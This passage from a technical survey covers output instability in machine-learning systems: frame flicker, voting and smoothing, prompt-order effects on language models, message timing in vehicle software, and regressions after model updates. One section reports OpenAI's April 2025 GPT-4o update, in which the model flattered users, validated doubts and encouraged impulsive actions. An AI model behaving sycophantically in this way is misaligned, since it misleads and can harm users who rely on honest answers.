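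Driving researchers have found that standard accuracy scores miss this problem. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, proposed a Stability Index that scores the steadiness of a detector's confidence and of the position, size and heading it assigns to each object. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) counts changes between consecutive frames in the output of models that map which parts of the space around a car are occupied, and scores moving and static objects separately.

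### Training for stability

Stability training penalises a model for treating two versions of one picture differently. Cidon and colleagues used the loss

L = L₀(x) + α L_s(x, x′)

where L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, x′ is an altered copy of the picture x, and L_s measures how far apart the model's outputs or internal representations are for the two. The constant α sets the weight of the stability penalty. If it is too large, training can succeed by giving every picture the same answer, which is stable but useless.

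They compared several ways of making x′, using photographs from the Samsung and the iPhone. Retraining without the stability penalty left 7.2% of images unstable. Adding random pixel noise reduced this to 5.1%, and pairing each Samsung photograph with an iPhone photograph of the same object reduced it to 3.9%. With only ten iPhone photographs per class, the rate was 4.2%. Random changes to colour, brightness and compression, which require no iPhone photographs, reduced instability from 6.6% to 4.5% with a different version of L_s.

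The paper claims a reduction of about 75% but does not state the baseline. The best result compared with ordinary retraining is a 46% reduction. In this test, the extra stability did not reduce accuracy, which rose slightly.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to driving. Their training method encourages a detector to give consistent predictions for the same object at different times and in altered copies of a scene.

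Jung and colleagues tried to stabilise models without retraining. They compared a model's internal values on original pictures and on variants that changed its answer, and found the main directions in which the values differed. When the top two tokens are close, their method weakens the model's internal values in those directions. This can restore the original answer, whether or not it was right. The method restored 67% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers on robot scenes with altered exposure, but it also changed 7.5% of the answers to unaltered pictures. With Gemma-3-12B on the physics questions, it restored half of the flipped answers and changed 30% of the answers to unaltered pictures.

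### Voting over several frames

A system that processes video can take the majority of its last three decisions. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three frames are wrong. When each frame has an independent chance p of error, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 2.3%, this is about 0.15%, or one wrong output every 22 seconds instead of 0.7 a second.

Photon and thermal noise are nearly independent between frames, but many other causes persist from one frame to the next. Three frames at 30 frames per second span less than a tenth of a second, so the same smudge is on the lens and the same shadow falls on the pedestrian in all three. Video compression makes frames more dependent on each other by copying parts of one frame into the next.

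If half of the variance in the margin comes from noise common to all three frames, each frame still has a 2.3% chance of error, but the vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time, six times as often as with independent errors. If all the noise is common, the vote doesn't help. The vote can even raise the error rate when glare or shadow changes the margin for a longer period. For example, if glare lowers the noise-free margin from 0.3 to −0.1, single frames are wrong 75% of the time and the vote is wrong 84% of the time.

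Using different models for the vote doesn't guarantee independence either. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 physics questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of them (76%), compared with 48% overall.

Voting also delays the response to a real change. A majority vote over n frames, where n is odd, needs (n + 1)/2 new frames to change its answer, which is (n − 1)/2 more than a system without a vote. At 30 frames per second, a three-frame vote adds 33 milliseconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers one metre. A nine-frame vote adds 133 milliseconds, or four metres.

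Instead of counting votes, a filter can average the scores themselves:

s̄ₜ = a sₜ + (1 − a) s̄ₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of the current frame, s̄ₜ is the smoothed score, and a smaller a gives more smoothing. For independent noise, the filter multiplies the variance by a / (2 − a). With a = 0.2, this factor is one ninth, so the standard deviation falls to a third. In the earlier example, the chance of a flip drops from Φ(−2) to Φ(−6), about one in a billion, but this figure is not reliable because it assumes that all the noise is independent. If half of the variance comes from causes that persist, the filter cannot remove that half, and the chance of a flip is about 0.4%. If the score suddenly changes from −0.3 to 0.3, the smoothed score becomes positive only on the fourth new frame, a delay of 100 milliseconds.

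Object trackers often use a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and speed, predicts where it will be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with each new detection. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) used one to deal with flicker in dashcam video. When the detector misses an object that it recently detected with high confidence, the system outputs the predicted box, up to a fixed number of consecutive misses. On 200 clips, this raised average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617.

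A drawback of the rule is that the system can keep reporting an object for a few frames after it has gone. Taherin and colleagues mainly wanted to save energy by running the detector on fewer frames, and they offer no guarantee for safety-critical use.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change within a certain distance of an input. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer under the noise is at least p, and p is greater than one half, the most probable answer stays the same for every picture within a distance

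R = τ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.

The formula for a linear flip explains the result. A linear classifier with margin m gives its usual answer under the noise with probability p = Φ(m / (τ‖w‖)). Rearranging gives m / ‖w‖ = τ Φ⁻¹(p), where m / ‖w‖ is the distance from the picture to the point where the classifier's answer changes. The linear classifier is the worst case, so for any other classifier with the same p, the smoothed answer stays the same up to at least this distance.

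The system cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from the noisy copies. Suppose that τ = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and that all 1,000 copies get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.993, which gives R = 0.62. With 100 copies R would be 0.38, and with 100,000 it would be 0.95. Each copy needs a full run of the model, so certifying 30 frames a second with 1,000 copies takes 30,000 runs a second.

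The certificate covers every change within R, including one that an attacker designs, but R is small compared with ordinary variation in a camera. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Random noise with a standard deviation of one of the usual 255 brightness steps moves the picture by about 1.5, more than twice the certified distance. Brightening a mid-grey picture by 5% moves it by almost 10. The smoothed classifier may well give the same answer after such changes, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A larger τ can extend the guarantee, but the added noise hides more detail and usually reduces accuracy. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

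Randomised smoothing adds a random draw r to a classifier that had none, to make it less sensitive to changes in x. When two labels are nearly tied, two runs on the same stored picture can return different answers, so practical versions return no answer if the label counts are too close. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't remove the 0.1% chance that the estimated lower limit on p is too high.

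## How do the order and timing of inputs change the result?

Two runs can receive the same data and still give different results if the data arrive in a different order or at different times. The order of a list within a single input, such as the answer options in a prompt, can affect a model's output. The order of the inputs can matter when a system carries state from one to the next, as an object tracker does. In a system with several components, such as a car, delays also determine which messages a component has received when it computes its result.

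### Inputs with no natural order

A LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser pulses, produces a set of points. A computer has to store them in some order, but that order carries no information about the scene. An order-invariant model gives the same output for every order. A standard design computes

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

A network φ processes each point separately, and a second network ρ computes the answer from the sum of φ's outputs. Changing the order of the points changes the sum only through rounding. Graph networks use the same idea for a node's neighbours. The drawback is that φ never processes two points together, so ρ has to compute relations between points, such as the width of an object, from a sum with a fixed number of dimensions.

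Changing the order of answer options, worked examples or retrieved documents can change a language model's answer, even when a person would consider the order irrelevant. Language models have to take order into account because word order carries meaning. They label each token with its position, and in most of them the computation for a token uses only that token and earlier ones. Such a model therefore processes the first answer option without the others and the last option with all of them available.

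### How often prompt order changes an answer

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions at temperature 0 and rotated the options, so that ABCD became BCDA, then CDAB, then DABC. They counted a question as flipped if the content of the model's chosen option changed between rotations. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a school science test.

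| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flipped | ARC accuracy | ARC flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

All four are small models. Stronger ones would probably flip less on these questions, since a model that is nearly always right rarely gives a different answer. The researchers ran the models through online services, so variation on the servers may have caused some of the flips.

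Overall scores can hide this instability. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but its flip rate hardly changed, at 53.3%. Order still affected individual answers, but the effects largely cancelled out in the average. The same instruction reduced GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate by about seven percentage points.

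Order can also affect models that don't write text one token at a time. *Maya a1* (2026) tested versions of a model that selects an option directly, and changing the order changed between 11% and 19% of their answers to 951 questions.

The order of worked examples in a prompt also affects accuracy. Across 15 models, *Order Matters* (2025) found a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points when the same examples were reordered. Choosing different examples had a larger effect in 13 of the models, though usually only slightly larger. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for order and 1.6 for choice. A developer who selects examples carefully but ignores their order therefore controls only part of the variation.

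### Making a prompt's order matter less

The most thorough remedy is to run the model on every order of the K options and average the probabilities:

p̄(option) = (1/K!) Σ p(option | order)

where the sum runs over all K! orders. The result cannot depend on the original order, but four options need 24 runs and ten need more than 3.6 million. Rotations need only K runs. A majority vote over rotations, combined with reasoning, gave the highest accuracy in seven of Hanna and Feng's eight combinations of model and test. It does not remove the effect of order completely. Swapping two options produces four prompts that were not among the original rotations, and these may lead to a different vote. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) treats the extra runs as a budgeting problem for small models, because a developer could spend the same computing power on more precise weights.

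Scoring each option in a separate prompt also removes the effect of option order, but the model can no longer compare the options. When Hanna and Feng asked for scores from 0 to 100, whether the answer was right depended on a tie for 5% of MMLU questions with Claude and 21% with Llama. On the 78 questions with an option such as "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with ordinary prompts.

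Set-Based Prompting, a 2024 method, changes a model's attention and position labels so that the order of options cannot affect the output. It has little effect on accuracy, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services do not have. Those customers can instead sort the options alphabetically every time. This takes almost no effort and makes the prompt repeatable, but the answer still depends on the order that sorting produces.

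### Systems that remember earlier inputs

Suppose a tracker estimates the distance to the car ahead. Its current estimate d is 20 metres, and it moves halfway towards each new detection z:

d ← d + 0.5(z − d)

It also estimates speed from the difference between the last two detections, which it assumes are 0.1 seconds apart. A camera detects the car at 18 metres, and 0.1 seconds later a radar detects it at 16 metres. If the camera's message takes longer to arrive, the tracker processes the same two detections in the opposite order:

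| | 18 m, then 16 m | 16 m, then 18 m |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the first detection | 19 m | 18 m |
| Estimate after the second detection | 17.5 m | 18 m |
| Estimated speed | approaching at 20 m/s | moving away at 20 m/s |

If the tracker moves a fraction a of the way towards each detection, swapping two consecutive detections z₁ and z₂ changes the distance estimate by a²(z₂ − z₁). Each later detection multiplies this difference by 1 − a, so in this example it falls below two centimetres after five more detections. By then, the wrong speed estimate may already have affected the braking.

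Yes-or-no states may not recover in this way. If a tracker confirms an object after two detections in a row, the sequence "found, found, missed" confirms it but "found, missed, found" does not. Some state doesn't depend on order, such as a plain average of all detections so far, which is the same in any order apart from rounding.

Recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers from each step to the next, generally behave like the tracker. In a chatbot, the conversation so far becomes part of the next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as its goal, the conversation, its memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The agent updates this state after every action. If an agent starts two searches at once and adds the results to its prompt as they arrive, network delays alone can change the prompt.

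*RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of input timing on a program that estimates a vehicle's path by matching successive LiDAR scans. The program ran in ROS 2, widely used software for passing messages between a robot's components, and kept at most one scan waiting. The researchers replayed one recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors. The path error was identical in every run on one AMD desktop processor but varied between runs on two server processors. A slow ARM processor could not keep up, and its estimates were badly wrong.

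All runs on all processors matched when the researchers fixed the order of the program's steps and advanced a simulated clock only after all pending work had finished. This method works only for testing, because real traffic keeps moving while a car's computer finishes its work. It also hides the ARM processor's slowness unless developers add artificial delays.

A deployed tracker can use timestamps instead. It can hold each detection for longer than the greatest expected delay and then process the detections in order of measurement, which delays every output. Or it can process detections as they arrive, save its recent states, and return to an earlier one when a late detection arrives. This takes memory and computing time, and it cannot undo an action that the car has already taken. Discarding late detections takes less memory and computing time but loses information.

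### A brake assistant that loses frames

Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, studied a demonstration brake assistant from AUTOSAR, an industry consortium that sets standards for car software. The demonstration is not intended for real cars. It processes video in five steps:

1. A component on one computer sends a video frame about every 50 milliseconds.
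2. An adapter on a second computer receives it.
3. A preprocessing component marks the lane in which the car is travelling.
4. A vision component uses the frame and the lane to find vehicles ahead and estimate their distance.
5. The last component decides whether to brake.

Each component on the second computer stores its newest input in a one-item buffer and checks the buffer every 50 milliseconds. If frames usually arrive one millisecond before the check, a frame that is two milliseconds late misses its check, and the following frame overwrites it before the next check. The component loses the late frame without reporting an error. The vision component needs both a frame and a lane, so it can also pair a frame with the lane from a different frame.

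Menard and colleagues ran the program 20 times, apparently with 100,000 frames each time, and counted lost and mismatched inputs. The error rate ranged from 0.018% to 22.25% and averaged 5.60%. At 20 frames per second, the best run had about one error every five minutes and the worst had more than four a second. They attribute the difference mainly to the offsets between the components' checks, which depend on when each component starts. They did not count how many braking decisions changed.

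Message order also varies between runs in more recent software. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark that imitates the 24 components of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Its planner receives six kinds of message. For 12 of the 15 possible pairs, the share of times one kind arrived before the other varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, one kind nearly always arrived first in some runs and nearly always second in others.

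The benchmark's components do dummy arithmetic, so it cannot show whether a real car would drive differently. Teper and colleagues cite an earlier study of real Autoware software to illustrate what could happen. If a car receives the commands "stop" and "reverse" but processes "reverse" without stopping first, it may try to reverse at high speed.

### Logical timestamps

Menard and colleagues fixed the brake assistant by giving each message a logical timestamp, a label that determines its place in the order regardless of when a processor handles it. If a component's input has timestamp t and the component must send its result within a deadline D, the result gets timestamp t + D. The receiver processes that result at

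t + D + L + E

where L is the longest time a message can spend on the network and E is the largest difference between the two computers' clocks. By then, every message with an earlier timestamp should have arrived, so the receiver can process them in order. The vision component waits for a frame and a lane with the same timestamp and treats a missing partner as an error.

The new version ran correctly and deterministically on the same computers. The researchers set deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds for the four components on the second computer and allowed 5 milliseconds for each message between them. The total delay is 75 milliseconds per frame, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 2.25 metres. Shorter deadlines reduce the delay but cause more errors. These errors are visible, whereas the original program lost frames without reporting it. The deadlines were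 estimates, and correct results are guaranteed only if the actual times never exceed them.

Teper and colleagues used the same principle in their benchmark. The order of messages became identical in all 20 runs, and the average delay from LiDAR to control signal was always 100.8 or 100.9 milliseconds. In ordinary ROS 2, the average ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds between runs, depending on how two timers lined up at the start. After start-up, the longest delay was about 102 milliseconds in both versions, so the method increased the average delay but not the worst case. The method cannot handle some programs, including those in which several components send messages on the same channel.

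### Inference times that vary with load

A neural network can give the right answer too late. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that computes a driving command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detected objects. If the detector is slightly slower in one run, the planner uses the objects from image 2 instead of image 3 and may issue a different command. The paper proposes publishing each result at a fixed time. The detector reads an image at 30 milliseconds and releases its result at 55, even if it finished earlier. The result reaches the planner's software at 59 milliseconds, in time for the command at 60. Huang and colleagues implemented this in a simulator. The simulator's results apply to a real vehicle only if the vehicle's detector also finishes within the 25 milliseconds allowed.

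*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) measured how load affects timing on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded systems. A small image classifier had to finish within 100 milliseconds. On the CPU, it took 14.5 milliseconds on average with no other work. When other programs used the processor, memory, disk and Bluetooth, the average rose to 104 milliseconds, and one run in a hundred took longer than 165. The CPU's outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would not have detected the delays. On the same computer's GPU, the average stayed at 10.6 milliseconds, and one run in a hundred took longer than 10.9.

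GPU inference times are not always so steady. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) gave an image classifier the same input 100,000 times and compared the longest time with the median. On a Jetson Orin NX, the longest was between 1.1 and 4.4 times the median, depending on the power setting and the run. On an NVIDIA L4 in a shared data centre, it reached 23.6 times the median, although no other job was using the GPU. These results do not necessarily contradict Swami's, because the two studies used different computers and a 99th percentile leaves out the slowest 1% of runs. At ten frames per second, that 1% is one frame every ten seconds.

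The input can also affect how long inference takes. Que and colleagues compared models that map the occupied space around a car. The standard deviation of the inference time was 27.5% of the mean for a model whose amount of work depends on the scene, and 1.1% for one that always does the same amount of work.

Delays can multiply when several networks run together. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran three networks on a server GPU, rather than an embedded one, to find objects, lanes and road areas in driving video. The system combined all three results for only 8.6% of 2,629 frames, partly because threads were still processing old frames from the queue. It treated results as simultaneous if their timestamps differed by less than 300 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels nine metres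 in that time.

Skipping outdated frames raised the share of objects that the detector found in time from 15% to 56%, although the share of combined frames fell slightly, to 8.1%. The paper's delay figures are less reliable, because it gives an average of 1,989 milliseconds before the change and a 99th percentile of 815, which cannot both be right when the maximum is 2,072.

Mismatches can be hard to notice even in a laboratory. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) describes an instrument that used the length of electrical pulses to tell the start of a test from individual inferences. Inference took between 80 and 250 milliseconds, so the instrument wrongly classified some slow inferences as start signals and paired the wrong measurements, but the summary statistics still looked normal.

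### Worst-case execution time

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a particular processor, over every possible input and starting condition. Engineers compare this time with the deadline. A circuit that always needs C clock cycles and runs at f cycles per second takes C/f seconds. Que and colleagues built an image-resizing circuit that needs 688,023 cycles and runs at 200 million cycles per second, so it takes 3.44 milliseconds for any scene.

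Most systems also have to wait for memory and other programs. A second circuit, which transfers camera data to an overhead map, needs about 4.7 milliseconds to compute. In the complete system it typically took 52.5 milliseconds because it had to fetch large tables from memory, and it took up to 88.7 milliseconds when the researchers deliberately overloaded the memory.

Measurement alone cannot establish the worst-case run time, because a slower run may still occur. If none of 100,000 independent frames is late, the true rate of late frames could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At ten frames per second, that rate would produce roughly one late frame an hour.

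Engineers can reduce the variation by removing its causes. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA moved control of each video frame from the CPU to the GPU. This reduced the variation in delay between camera and display from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. However, every step then has to run on the GPU, one after another, and the measurement does not prove an upper limit.

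Que and colleagues also use a watchdog, a separate program that enforces the deadline. If a new map is not ready in time, the watchdog publishes the previous one, shifted to account for the car's movement and marked as out of date. In a test of 300,000 frames, an output always appeared within 110.2 milliseconds. The test used a stand-in workload because the full model took about 1.3 seconds per frame on their hardware. The watchdog guarantees an output, but that output may be out of date, so a pedestrian who first appears in a frame whose map is late will be missing from the published map.

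## What changes when the model is updated after deployment?

Developers keep changing deployed systems, sometimes by replacing the software around a model and sometimes by replacing the model itself. Some systems also change their own weights while in service. Besides periodic replacement and online learning, Hu and Prakash list models that learn as part of a shared collective, such as a fleet of cars. The table adds two more kinds of update and runs roughly from the least change to the most:

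| Kind of update | What changes | What developers can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New serving software | computing conditions c, sometimes the decoder | each software release |
| Scheduled replacement | potentially every weight in θ | each new model |
| Test-time adaptation | a few parameters, in response to recent inputs | the method, but not the parameters it will produce |
| Online learning | potentially every weight, after each input | the method and the starting weights |
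| Fleet learning | weights that many devices share | each shared version, if developers hold it back for testing |

### New software, same weights

A new release of serving software may choose different kernels, which changes the rounding and flips some near-ties. Faults in the software can do far more damage. Between August and early September 2025, three faults worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), they were due to "infrastructure bugs alone":

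- **Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.
- **Corrupted tokens.** On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question.
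- **Token selection.** Some operations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they could disagree about which token was most probable, and the best token sometimes disappeared from consideration. New code corrected this, and engineers removed an old workaround. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, that search could return completely wrong results.

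Anthropic does not mention newly trained weights in any of the three cases, but it does not say whether the servers for long prompts ran exactly the same weights as the others.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups all missed the problems. The company says this was because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, the evaluations were noisy, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. It announced on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

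### New weights in GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each such update includes new post-training, in which the company trains the model further on example answers and then rewards it for good ones. For this update, the rewards were based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward that had limited this behaviour.

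The company released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. This altered the model's input but not its weights. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a fault in one set of weights can reach a very large number of people within a day or two.

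### Negative flips

A new model can be better on average and still fail on cases that used to work. A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Suppose that developers run both versions on the same 10,000 cases and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
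| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 250 of the old version's errors (positive flips) but fails on 150 cases that the old version handled correctly (negative flips), for a net gain of 100 cases. Negative flips make up more than a third of the new version's errors. A driver who knows that a lane-keeping system fails at a certain junction can take over there, but has no reason to expect a failure on a bend that the system has handled for two years.

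Published flip rates use two denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all cases, which gives 1.5% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 1.58%. The two rates are much further apart when the old version was often wrong.

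Flips can occur even without new training data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that a new network design trained on the same data can make fewer errors overall, but on different inputs. Replacing a component outside the model can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines flips that appear when developers change the retriever, which finds documents for a language model to use.

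Sheng and Lu turned sampling off and measured flips in five updates to open-weight language models with seven to nine billion weights. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of previously right answers that became wrong. MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems.

| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro flips | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K flips |
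|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

The MMLU-Pro rates are high partly because some of the old models' right answers were probably lucky guesses. The models answered without writing out any reasoning and got only 28% to 42% of the questions right. Measured as a share of all questions, Qwen3's rate is 12.2% rather than 29.3%. Larger models that reason before answering may flip less.

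One answer from each version is not enough to tell a lasting change from chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore tested two of the same updates by asking each version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with sampling on. Llama 3.1 did clearly better than its predecessor on 11.0% of questions and clearly worse on 10.3%. For Qwen3, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 2.8 for Qwen3, and it fell in physics for Llama 3.1 and in law for Qwen3.

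Cacioli counts a difference of two or more right answers in ten as a clear change. This threshold is lenient, because chance alone produces a difference at least that large about half the time when a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Most of the changes were larger, with a median of five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. When Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions with sampling off, a quarter of the apparent changes did not meet the threshold, and the comparison missed 42% of the changes that did.

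### Training a model to flip less

The most common remedy is distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the outputs of another model as well as to give the right answers. Plain distillation from the old model would also pass on its mistakes. Focal distillation, which *Positive-Congruent Training* proposed, gives extra weight to the cases that the old model got right:

L = L₀ + λ Σᵢ (α + βcᵢ) dᵢ

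Here L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, dᵢ is the distance between the two models' outputs on case i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the imitation.

Another remedy is to average the outputs of several independently trained models, so that their individual quirks partly cancel out. Running them all in service takes a lot of compute, so a method called ELODI distils the average into a single model.

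*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses updates that add new categories, which compete with the old ones and narrow their margins. During training, the method adds a constant k to the score of every new category, so an old category has to beat the new ones by an extra k. The constant is removed after training, but the wider margin remains. To avoid neglecting the new categories, the method also distils from both the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way.

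They trained an old model on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and new models on all 1,000. The flip rates below are shares of all test images in the old categories, while the error rates cover every category. ResNet-18 is a smaller image network than ResNet-50.

| Training of the new model | Flips, ResNet-18 | Error, ResNet-18 | Flips, ResNet-50 | Error, ResNet-50 |
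|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.15% | 32.88% | 6.14% | 26.38% |
| Focal distillation | 8.09% | 32.69% | 5.21% | 26.03% |
| ELODI | 7.61% | 32.13% | 4.27% | 24.36% |
| Margin-preserving | 6.09% | 32.76% | 3.79% | 24.95% |

Compared with ordinary training, the new method removes about a third of the flips without reducing accuracy, although ELODI makes fewer errors overall. Even the best result leaves nearly four flips per hundred images, so these methods reduce the need for testing less than their names suggest.

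Developers can also keep the old model running and choose between the old and new models' answers, or combine them, case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists this among the established approaches. It is hard to know which answer to trust. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence from the new model was a fairly good sign of a flip. When Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had got wrong, as a deployed system must, confidence was only slightly better than guessing.

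The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three tests, on programming problems, this repaired 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, routing by the same kind of risk signal left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by 0.3 points, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

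### Version pinning

Customers who use a hosted model through an API can often request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that points to the latest one. This practice, called version pinning, should keep θ the same, but the provider can still change the hardware and serving software, so pinning does not protect against faults like those at Anthropic. It also ends when the provider retires the version, and ordinary ChatGPT users could not use it to avoid the GPT-4o update.

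Customers usually cannot directly check whether a pinned model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each one model from one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer. Rounding and server load make these probabilities vary, so the researchers compared 24-hour averages and flagged only shifts far larger than an endpoint's usual variation.

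The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new infrastructure, so the 37 cases are evidence that hosted models change without notice, but not a count of replaced models.

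*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from output tokens alone. This matters because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return probabilities. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer, because the top two tokens must then be nearly tied. Even a small change in the weights can noticeably alter how often each token appears. Server load can also alter these frequencies, so a shift is a reason to investigate but not proof that the weights have changed.

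### Adapting a few parameters during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a frozen model slightly to suit new conditions, such as fog or a different camera, without needing correct labels. Many methods change only the normalisation layers, which in image networks often compute

z = γ(x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is an internal value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned constants. A simple method replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the latest batch of images. Other methods also adjust γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. Both approaches make the result for one image depend on the images processed around it.

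This works well if each batch contains a typical mixture of scenes, but consecutive video frames are correlated. Suppose that a value x is about 2 in frames with a pedestrian and about 0 in frames without one, and that half of the training frames contain pedestrians. Then μ = 1 and σ = 1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the detector gets z = 1 or z = −1 and reports a pedestrian when z is positive. A new camera adds 3 to every value:

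| Frames in the batch | Values of x | Errors without adaptation | Errors with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera, half with pedestrians | 0 and 2 | 0% | 0% |
| New camera, half with pedestrians | 3 and 5 | 50% | 0% |
| Old camera, empty road | about 0 | 0% | about 50% |
| New camera, empty road | about 3 | 100% | about 50% |

On an empty road, adaptation sets μ to the average of the empty frames. Random noise then puts about half of those frames above the average, and the detector reports pedestrians in them. On a crowded street, it would miss about half the pedestrians for the same reason.

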